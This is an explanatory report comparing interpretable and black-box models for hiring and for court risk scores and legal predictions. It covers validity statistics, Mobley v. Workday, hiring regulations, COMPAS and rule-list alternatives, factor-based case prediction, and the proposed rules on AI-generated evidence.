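Suppose the firm has rated 200 recent hires and tests two models on them, having trained both on other people. The models are right or wrong together on 180. The black box alone is right on 11, and the CBM alone is right on 9, so the black box leads by 1 percentage point. With b and c for the two counts and n for the number of hires,

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(20 − 0.02) / 200 = 2.2 points

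The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from −3.4 points (the CBM is better) to +5.4 points (the CBM is worse). Narrowing the margin of error to 1 point either way would take about 3,800 rated hires if the models kept disagreeing at the same rate.

Many firms have data on fewer than 200 employees. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes a vendor, pymetrics, that trained each client's model on at least 50 current employees. If a score had a correlation of 0.30 with the ratings of 50 people, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 0.02 to 0.53, so the test could be anything from nearly useless to excellent.

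An interval this wide doesn't show that the gap is small. A firm could lose 4 points of accuracy without noticing. A vendor that pools data from many clients can measure the gap much more precisely, so an employer should ask it for the comparison.

The firm's past choices can also bias the comparison against a readable model. If the firm has always hired people with strong technical skills, nearly everyone in its data has them, and a "technical skills" score can't separate good hires from poor ones. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) calculate the size of this effect, called range restriction, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. If a firm hires the top half of applicants on a score, the spread of that score among hires is 60 percent of the spread among applicants. If the firm hired on a different measure that has a correlation of 0.5 or less with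 the score, the figure usually stays above 90 percent. A CBM built from the firm's existing criteria may therefore look worse when tested on the firm's hires than it would on applicants, while a black box that found new signals in the CV would be less affected.

### Structured interviews as a bottleneck made by people

In a structured interview, the employer works out what the job requires, asks every candidate the same questions, has interviewers rate each answer on a fixed scale, and combines the ratings by a rule. The interviewer acts as g, turning the candidate's answers into named scores, and the rule acts as f. An unstructured interview is closer to a black box, because the interviewer talks to the candidate and forms an overall impression.

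*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) summarises how well each method predicts job performance. Validity is the correlation between a candidate's score and later performance, corrected for noise in the performance ratings. About a tenth of settings fall below the low estimate. The last column converts the revised validity into the chance that the higher-scoring of two random candidates is the better performer, again assuming that scores and performance follow bell curves.

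| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Low estimate | Picks the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Scored questions about a person's past, weighted by outcomes | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 62% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 60% |
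| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52% |

Most estimates fell because earlier researchers had corrected too heavily for range restriction. They took the correction from studies of applicants and applied it to every study, although about 80 percent tested current employees, whom employers had usually hired on some other basis. A newer analysis, using only studies from this century, lowers the estimate for cognitive tests further, to 0.23.

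Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) dispute the ranking in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*. They object that it corrects some methods for range restriction and not others, and that it compares ways of measuring, such as interviews, with things to be measured, such as ability. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, reply that most of these objections are unrelated to their cautious approach to corrections. *Revisiting predictor-criterion construct congruence* (2023) argues that interviews predict well when a job analysis determines what they measure, and it credits these criteria more than the interview format.

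The newest figures for interviews are less encouraging. In *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs* (2025), Wingate, Bourdage and Steel pooled results on more than 30,000 people. Recruiting News Network's *Are job interviews failing us* (2024) reports that interviews of both kinds explained only about 9 percent of the variation in performance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.30.

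The validity of structured interviews is only 0.02 higher than that of job knowledge tests. That is too small a difference to show that they are better, since Sackett and colleagues estimate that the validity of structured interviews ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 depending on the setting. The evidence that structured interviews beat unstructured ones is stronger, because the advantage appears in both the 1998 and the revised estimates. Human judges therefore seem to be more accurate when they have to use named criteria.

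That advantage may not carry over to models. Unstructured interviews are flawed partly because the questions and the interviewer's mood vary between candidates. A black-box model already applies the same function to every CV, so a bottleneck can't make it more consistent.

### Machine scoring with and without a rubric

Nobody seems to have published a test of a CBM on real CVs or interviews with job performance as the outcome. Several studies come close, but each leaves out part of the comparison.

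*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) had language models judge the same CVs in several ways, including pass or fail, a single score, and a rubric of qualifications. The researchers then added or removed qualifications. Every model reliably detected an added qualification when it used the rubric. This shows that the rubric scores respond to the right evidence, but not that people who score well do better work.

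*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) has a language model rate each interview answer from 1 to 5 and then make a hiring decision. The prompt for that decision contains both the ratings and the candidate's full answers, so the model can use information that the ratings leave out, which a true bottleneck would prevent. An employer that builds a system like this should pass on only the ratings, or add them up with a fixed rule. *Beyond the Resumé* (2026) describes an automated interviewer that scores traits from a rubric, but tests it only on simulated applicants.

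The accuracy a CBM appears to give up depends on which end-to-end black box it is compared with. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), a model trained specifically on hiring data had an AUC of 0.85, and the best general-purpose language model had 0.77. An employer that compared a CBM only with the language model could underestimate the accuracy loss by 0.08 in AUC. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) predicted hiring managers' decisions from CVs with an AUC of 0.68, even though the managers had also seen an interview. This AUC measures agreement with the managers, who may be wrong.

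The accuracy gaps that Sun and colleagues found on reviews and news apply only partly to hiring, because a CV seldom contains anything as decisive as a complaint about price in a restaurant review. Noisy performance ratings would also shrink the measured gap. The tests for leakage and side channels apply fully, because they require labelled concepts and decisions but no performance data.

An employer can also check a model without waiting for outcomes. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) requires that relevant qualifications affect the decision and that irrelevant details do not. The employer can test both requirements by editing CVs, for example by adding a required licence to one copy and an unrelated hobby to another. A black-box model can pass these tests too, but with a bottleneck model the employer can also see which concept score changed.

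### What an employer must show in the United States

The federal law on employment discrimination, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, itself allows disparate-impact claims, so the dispute over whether the credit statute does so has no counterpart here. University of Miami Law Review's *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* sets out the steps:

1. The applicant identifies a neutral practice that has a statistically significant effect on a protected group.
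2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative that meets the employer's needs with less effect on the group, and that the employer refused to adopt.

Federal guidance uses the same impact ratio as in the lending example, comparing each group with the one that has the highest selection rate. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign if the difference in selection rates is also statistically significant. The firm that hired 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women has a ratio of 0.5, and the difference is 4.3 standard errors from zero, past the usual threshold of 1.96. If it had hired 6 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio would be the same, but the difference would be only 1.3 standard errors from zero.

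The employer has to make this check for each job. Bommasani and colleagues examined 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had screened with online games for 1,746 positions. Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model, and overall its models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But 10.6 percent of the positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received 26 percent of Black applicants' applications.

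A readable model makes the second step easier because job-relatedness does not always require outcome data. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, describe three kinds of evidence for it. Criterion-related evidence is a correlation between the selection procedure and job performance, which a firm with 50 hires can barely estimate. Construct evidence shows that the procedure measures a trait that matters for the job. Content evidence shows that it samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. A firm can support the criterion "has administered a payroll for 50 or more staff" by showing that the job consists of administering a payroll, but it can't do this for a black box whose criteria nobody can state.

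The Guidelines rule out content evidence for inferred traits such as personality, judgement and leadership. A "leadership" concept would therefore need other support, but the job description could support "has supervised a team". Content evidence also fails if the concept score leaks, because the firm would be defending a criterion that the model doesn't really use.

For the third step, the employer can remove one criterion at a time and recalculate the impact ratio and the validity. Sackett and colleagues did something similar with six selection methods. The best weighted combination had a validity of 0.61 with the cognitive test and 0.56 without it. Among combinations of the same number of methods, those with and without the cognitive test were about equally valid on average. The average difference between Black and White candidates is 0.79 standard deviations on cognitive tests and 0.23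 on structured interviews, so an applicant could suggest replacing the cognitive test with a structured interview.

A firm can also search for fairer versions of a black box, by retraining it without certain inputs or by choosing among equally accurate models. But the firm will find it harder to explain which job requirement the difference between two versions reflects. A readable model can also hurt the employer, since an applicant's lawyers can try the same deletions and find a fairer version that the employer overlooked. With either model, retraining after a deletion can bring the disparity back, as in the career-break example.

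### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading US lawsuit over hiring software is still far from a verdict. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023 after employers that used its tools rejected him more than 100 times. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court held that Workday was not an employment agency but could be an "agent" of its customers, because they had plausibly delegated to it the job of advancing and rejecting candidates. A vendor may therefore be liable along with the employer.

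In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants over 40 join a collective age discrimination claim against Workday. In June 2026, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, it let the plaintiffs proceed with a claim that the software filters people by "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, which can affect people with disabilities. In July it refused to let Workday appeal early against the ruling that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age law. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists both the June and July rulings. In September the plaintiffs asked for permission to sue as a class. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), they allege that Workday trains its tools on employers' existing workforces and so repeats old biases, which Workday denies.

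On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those people. It also says applicants describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, and has not yet decided whether the software discriminated.

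Much of this dispute is about missing records. An employer that stored each applicant's concept scores, the weights and the resulting decision could show whether the software had scored someone and whether employment gaps counted, which could help either side.

### Federal enforcement, cities and states

Private lawsuits matter more because federal enforcement has declined. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that even before the order, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had not itself sued over an employer's use of AI, though it had filed a brief supporting Mobley.

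New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish impact ratios by sex and race. It doesn't require them to show that the tools' criteria relate to the job. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but enforcement has been weak. The city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. In December 2025, the state comptroller's auditors reported at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

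State rules go further in some respects:

- Illinois has prohibited AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring since January 2026. Employers must tell applicants when they use AI, and they can't use postcodes as a stand-in for protected groups.
- California's rules, in force since October 2025, apply its discrimination law to automated systems and require employers to keep the related records for four years. Testing for bias can help an employer's defence.
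- Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, as Mills reports.
- Colorado's 2024 law would give rejected applicants the principal reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal to a person where feasible. The legislature postponed it to June 2026, and an employer there should check which version now applies.

Colorado's original requirements suit a bottleneck model best, because an applicant can correct a concept score more easily than an unexplained overall score. The Illinois and New York rules concern effects, which an employer can measure just as well for a black-box model. The EU's AI Act treats both hiring and credit scoring as high-risk.

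### Gaming the criteria and formalising a poor idea of merit

Applicants who know the criteria can write their CVs to match. Suppose 30 of 100 applicants have a required skill and only they claim it. If half of the other 70 start claiming it too, 65 people pass, and only 46 percent of them have the skill. The score is now much less useful, even though the model correctly identifies what every CV claims.

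Keeping the model secret gives limited protection. If an employer screens with a widely available language model, applicants can test drafts on the same model until the score goes up. They may also gain from wording alone. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tests for this by rewriting the CVs of 102 invented candidates in 17 occupations and checking that the facts stay the same. An employer could run the same test on its own model and reject any concept whose score changes with the phrasing.

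Employers are better protected if they use criteria they can verify, or criteria that applicants can meet only by becoming better at the job. An employer can check a licence with the issuing body and test a claimed skill with a work sample. According to Sackett and colleagues, one advantage of work samples and knowledge tests is that candidates can improve through study and practice, and employers can tell them how. A CV screen can't verify much by itself, so employers should probably use it only to decide who takes the test.

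A readable model can also make a poor idea of merit look rigorous. *Explaining First Impressions* (2018) describes a research competition in which models judged people's apparent personality from videos and recommended whom to interview based on appearance alone. The named traits made the recommendations easier to explain but didn't make them relevant to any job. "Years of experience", a more ordinary criterion, has an estimated validity of only 0.07, even though it seems sensible. *Decision Traces* (2026) likewise questions how well keywords for experience predict the performance of insurance agents.

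Black boxes have the same problem when the outcome they learn from is a poor one. The pymetrics models learned to distinguish a client's current employees from random people, so they gave higher scores to applicants who resembled existing staff. With named criteria, a manager or a court can at least object to a particular one, but they may not if it sounds reasonable, so each criterion needs evidence from the job or from outcomes. The harm also spreads when many employers use the same vendor. Of the applicants who applied to ten pymetrics positions, 4 percent got a negative recommendation every time, more than would be expected by chance.

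Even well-chosen criteria can keep a firm hiring the same kind of person. The standard model in Li and colleagues' study would have cut the share of Black and Hispanic people among those interviewed from 9.4 to 4.2 percent. Their alternative adds a bonus for uncertainty to each applicant's predicted chance of success. If two applicants each have a predicted 20 percent chance, the firm interviews the one whose background it knows less about, then learns from the result. This would have raised the Black and Hispanic share to 24.3 percent. The firm would have hired 27 percent of the people interviewed, slightly less than with the standard model but far more than the recruiters' 10 percent. A firm using a readable rubric could similarly reserve some interviews for applicants whose scores are the least certain. Those interviews would also supply some of the outcomes missing from its data.

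## Legal decisions: court risk scores and prediction from legal factors

Courts lose very little accuracy by choosing a risk score that defendants can read. On records from Florida and Kentucky, the best interpretable models had AUCs within 0.03 of those of the best black boxes, and a list of three rules did as well as COMPAS, the secret commercial score that many US courts use. Predicting how a court will decide a case is harder, because the facts are in text. An early program correctly predicted about 92 percent of trade secret cases when people had read the cases for it, but only about two-thirds when software read them.

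Courts also need different things from the two kinds of system, because a risk score forecasts what a defendant will do, while the other kind predicts what a judge will decide. Later events can show whether a risk score was right. A court that adopted a predicted judgment would still have to give the losing side its reasons.

### COMPAS against people recruited online

COMPAS turns the answers to 137 questions, such as whether a defendant's parents have ever been in jail, into a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 5 to 7 count as medium risk and 8 to 10 as high (*Understanding risk with FOTRES?*). The best-known tests of COMPAS use records from Broward County, Florida. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) analysed these records for the news organisation ProPublica in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

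In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked 400 people online to predict whether defendants in those records would reoffend within two years. Each participant read 50 short descriptions, which gave seven facts about a defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record, and learned after each answer whether it was correct. They were right 62 percent of the time on average, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. Taking the majority vote of 20 people on each defendant raised accuracy to 67 percent. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that a logistic regression using the same seven facts reached 66.6 percent. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), age and number of prior convictions were enough to match COMPAS. With 1,000 defendants in the sample, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points,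 which is too large to rank COMPAS, the majority votes and the regression.

Critics replied that the experiment made the task too easy for people. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, point out that participants saw only facts known to predict reoffending, and that the feedback taught them which ones mattered. A judge has to find those facts in a long case file and rarely learns how a case turned out. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, found that the same answers also gave risk estimates that were too extreme when the share of people predicting reoffending was read as a probability (18 out of 20, for example, as a 90 percent risk). Logistic regression and boosted trees gave probabilities much closer to what happened.

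In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people and varied the conditions. The table shows accuracy on the Broward records.

| Outcome and conditions | People | COMPAS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest, with feedback | 64% | 65% | 68% |
| Any rearrest, no feedback | 62% | 65% | 68% |
| Violent rearrest, with feedback | 83% | 89% | 89% |
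| Violent rearrest, no feedback | 60% | 89% | 89% |

Police rearrested only 11 percent of these defendants for a violent crime, so predicting no violence for anyone would also be right 89 percent of the time. Lin and colleagues also ranked people by risk, which is more informative. In one state, participants who read 15 facts about each person placed 58 percent of the eventual reoffenders in the riskier half of the list, barely better than chance. The LSI-R, an existing checklist, placed 74 percent there, and a logistic regression placed 80 percent.

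Dressel and Farid rejected the criticism about feedback. Farid told Scientific American that the people who use COMPAS at work have more expertise than the participants did. He may be right, but the critics doubt the value of expertise without feedback on outcomes.

The replies make a good case for statistics over unaided judgment, but they don't defend COMPAS's 137 questions or its secrecy. In Lin and colleagues' own test, a regression using five facts was 3 points more accurate than COMPAS.

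### Rules and scores that fit on a card

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) presents CORELS, an algorithm that finds the provably best short rule list for a dataset. On the Broward records, it produced a list that predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Across ten test sets, CORELS lists averaged 66.5 percent accuracy and COMPAS averaged 66.0 percent, each with a standard deviation of almost 2 points.

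The list is no fairer than COMPAS. Both wrongly predict rearrest much more often for Black defendants than for White ones. But anyone can see that the list uses age, sex and prior offences, and can argue about whether it should.

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) made a broader comparison, predicting six kinds of reoffending, such as violent or drug crime, over both six months and two years. The table shows the AUC gap between the best interpretable model and the best black box.

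| Data | Two-year predictions | Six-month predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Broward County, 1,954 records | 0.003 to 0.017 | 0.002 to 0.026 |
| Kentucky, about 250,000 records | 0.007 to 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.015 |

The many-good-models argument would predict differences this small for such a noisy outcome. The "black boxes" include logistic regressions with too many terms to read, and these did best on several Broward tasks. On the much larger Kentucky dataset, boosted trees always came first, but by at most 0.015.

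The smallest models in the study have three lines. The Kentucky model, which predicts any reoffending within two years, gives one point each for having at least two, at least three and at least five prior arrests.

| Prior arrests | Points | Predicted chance of reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 12% |
| 2 | 1 | 27% |
| 3 or 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 or more | 3 | 73% |

This scorecard is less accurate than the larger interpretable models. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a published scorecard that Kentucky already used, had an AUC 0.003 higher. But a defendant can check this scorecard by counting. She can also see that it leaves out how long ago the arrests were, and ask the judge to allow for that.

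Moving a model to another place reduced accuracy far more than making it readable did. When Wang and colleagues trained black boxes in Kentucky and used them to predict general reoffending in Broward, AUC fell by 0.035 to 0.060. When they trained models in Broward and used them in Kentucky, AUC fell by 0.051 to 0.086 for black boxes and by 0.046 to 0.120 for interpretable models. Some of this drop may come from different definitions of reoffending, because the Broward data counted any new charge and the Kentucky data counted only convictions. Even so, a county that has bought a black box trained elsewhere might well gain accuracy by replacing it with a scorecard fitted to its own records.

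### What Eric Loomis could check

In 2013, Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser offences, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk, the judge mentioned this at sentencing, and Loomis got six years in prison. He argued that relying on a secret formula violated his right to due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State v. Loomis* (2016), and in 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

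The Wisconsin court reasoned that Loomis could check the answers on his questionnaire, since they came from public records or from him, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The report containing the score must also include warnings to judges that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups and can't single out individuals, and that studies have questioned how it classifies minority offenders.

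Checking the answers doesn't show a defendant how much each one affected the score. If a clerk had recorded six prior arrests for Loomis instead of four, he could have had the form corrected, but he couldn't have shown the judge how much the mistake had raised his score. With the Kentucky scorecard he could have, because six arrests give 73 percent and four give 50. Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account, but he couldn't find out how much it changed his score. The warnings to judges don't solve this problem, because they contain only general cautions and don't indicate whether the score is too high or too low.

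As with a lender's tables, the inputs here already have names, so a published scorecard would have given Loomis what he lacked.

Outsiders also disagree about what COMPAS does because its formula is secret. ProPublica's reporters had to infer how it worked by fitting a regression to the scores, and they concluded that race affected the scores even after allowing for age and criminal history. Wang and colleagues object that the regression assumed a straight-line effect of age, which COMPAS does not seem to have, so it could have attributed an effect of age to race. Rudin describes this weakness in post-hoc explanations.

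### Predicting a case from its factors

Researchers in AI and law have long described cases by their legal factors, which are recurring facts that favour one side. In a trade secret dispute, for example, the plaintiff's case is stronger if she took security measures and weaker if she disclosed the information in negotiations. *Automatically Classifying Case Texts and Predicting Outcomes* (2009), by Kevin Ashley and Stefanie Brüninghaus, describes their two-part system based on these factors. One program, SMILE, read a summary of the facts and marked which of 26 factors were present. Another, IBP, then predicted the winner from the factors alone. The system has the structure of a concept bottleneck, with SMILE as g and IBP as f, except that f is a legal argument instead of a weighted sum.

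IBP reasons roughly as follows:

1. It divides the claim into issues, such as whether the information was a trade secret and whether the defendant misappropriated it, and sorts the factors by issue.
2. If all the factors on an issue favour one side, that side wins the issue.
3. If the factors conflict, IBP looks up past cases that share them. When one side won most of those cases, IBP tries to explain the exceptions by other factors that were present in them. If it succeeds, that side wins the issue, and if it fails, IBP makes no prediction on it.
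4. It combines the issues according to the legal rule for the claim.

A lawyer can dispute any of these steps, for instance by arguing that her client's case is more like an exception than like the majority.

IBP predicted about 92 percent of some 180 cases correctly when people assigned the factors. Accuracy fell to about two-thirds when SMILE assigned them from the text. IBP used the same method both times, so the loss of roughly 25 points came from SMILE's reading errors. Small errors add up over 26 factors, as typing errors do on the long COMPAS form.

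Language models read much better than SMILE did, so much of that loss has probably disappeared, but they may still have trouble choosing and using the factors. In *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024) had a language model draw up lists of factors from court opinions. With a little human help, the lists predicted outcomes moderately well, but not as well as lists written by experts. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) asked eight language models to argue from precedents described by their factors. The models rarely invented factors, but they often left out relevant ones. Most also produced an argument when the cases had no factors in common, despite instructions to stop. Newer models may well do better.

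A court or law firm can measure its own loss of accuracy by repeating Ashley and Brüninghaus's comparison and adding a black box that reads the full text. It should take the facts from documents that the parties filed before the decision. A judge who has concluded that a company was careless with its secrets will probably emphasize details such as an unlocked filing cabinet, so the facts in a published judgment already point to the result. This may have inflated IBP's accuracy too, since its factors came from decided cases. The test cases should also be newer than the language model's training data, or the model may reproduce outcomes it was trained on.

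### Reasons as part of the judgment

Even if a black box predicted judgments with 98 percent accuracy and a factor-based system with 90 percent, there would be a strong argument against letting the black box decide cases. A judgment binds the losing party because a court has heard them and applied the law to the facts it found. The court's reasons let the party see that this happened, let an appeal court find legal mistakes, and show later courts what legal principle the case established. A correct result without reasons does none of this. The European Court of Human Rights treats reasons as part of the right to a fair trial, and the EU's AI Act puts systems that help judges apply the law in its high-risk category.

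Accuracy also means less here than in lending, because it only measures how often predicted judgments match what judges decided. If a court had misread a statute for 30 years, a model trained on its decisions would score as very accurate for repeating the mistake.

A fair legal decision doesn't always need written reasons. Juries usually convict people without giving any, and in *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted this in principle, as long as the rest of the trial lets the accused understand the verdict. But a jury hears the evidence in open court and follows a judge's directions on the law, and a black-box model would need equivalent safeguards.

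A harder objection is that judges may decide by instinct and write their reasons afterwards. This matters less in law than it would for a loan refusal, because an appeal court asks whether the reasons support the result, whatever first led the judge to it. By the same logic, a black box could choose the outcome and a language model could write a sound judgment for it. That might be acceptable where the law allows only one answer. But in sentencing and bail, good reasons often support several outcomes. Something unstated, such as the defendant's race, could determine the choice each time while every written judgment looked sound. People therefore need to know the actual grounds for the result in these decisions. A bottleneck can supply them if it passes the tests for leakage and side channels.

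### When a less accurate score detains the wrong people

A serious objection to requiring checkable grounds for risk scores is that a less accurate score puts more of the wrong people in jail. Suppose judges detain 2,000 of 10,000 defendants before trial. If they follow a black-box score, 1,000 of those detained would have reoffended if released. If they follow a readable score, 960 would have. The readable score therefore leads judges to jail 40 more people who would not have reoffended and release 40 more who do. Appeals won't easily correct these errors, however clear the score is, because a detained person can't prove what she would have done if released.

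The gap between readable scores and black boxes is small compared with the gap between scores and judges. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) found evidence that judges release many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones. It estimated that an algorithm could cut pretrial jailing in New York City by about 42 percent without any increase in crime. That algorithm was a black box, but a readable one would probably keep most of the benefit, since the two kinds of model performed similarly in Kentucky.

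The cut-off for detention can matter even more than the choice of model. In the Kentucky data, 0.7 percent of people, or 70 in 10,000, reoffended violently within six months. If a score flags the 1,000 it rates riskiest and catches half of the 70, it also flags 965 people who would not have reoffended violently. Even if it caught all 70, it would flag 930 others. MIT's *The Problem with Risk Assessment Tools* (2017) objects that scores such as the PSA label people as dangerous without giving judges the underlying probability, so judges may overestimate the danger and detain too many people. If the score catches half, a flagged defendant has a 3.5 percent chance of reoffending violently within six months, and a judge who saw that number might well release the defendant.

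The benefit also depends on how judges use the score. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that Kentucky's use of the PSA widened the racial gap in pretrial release, apparently because judges in different counties applied it differently. Within a county, Black and White defendants saw similar increases in release.

### Court rules on machine-generated evidence

When a party offers a model's output as evidence at trial, the judge has to decide whether it is reliable enough to admit. In US federal courts, Rule 702 sets the standard for expert witnesses, but it doesn't clearly cover AI output that a party presents without an expert. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has drafted Rule 707 to fill this gap. It would require such output to be based on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The party would ordinarily have to bring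 an expert to explain the system.

Under the note to the May 2026 draft, if nobody can explain how a black-box system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party has not shown it to be reliable. The party can overcome this with an expert who describes how the system learned and with validation studies that show a low error rate, so enough accuracy can make up for a missing explanation. A factor-based system would still have an advantage, because courts should also consider whether the other side received information like that which a human expert would disclose, and a list of factors comes close to that.

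Rule 707 may never take effect, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts the earliest possible start more than three years away. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Most commenters thought the original wording, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad. In June 2026 the committee's parent body sent the rule back for revision and further study, according to the law firm Proskauer. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Lexvisio (2026) gives October 15 as the date for a conference with technical experts.

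Even if Rule 707 takes effect, it won't help someone in Loomis's position. It would not bind state courts, and the federal rules of evidence generally don't apply to bail and sentencing hearings, where courts rely on risk scores most directly.

Ontario may adopt rules on AI-generated evidence sooner. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that a committee has sent the province's attorney general draft rules for civil cases and expected revised wording in November. The rules would let a judge require a party to identify the AI system, its training data and its inputs, and to show that the output is valid and reliable. A party could keep its prompts private, since they may reveal legal strategy, but the judge could then exclude the evidence. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee, gives the example that asking a system to compare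 an employee's productivity with her colleagues' would produce a materially different answer from asking it to compare her lack of productivity. A system that checks the same list of factors in every case makes it harder for a party to slant the question.
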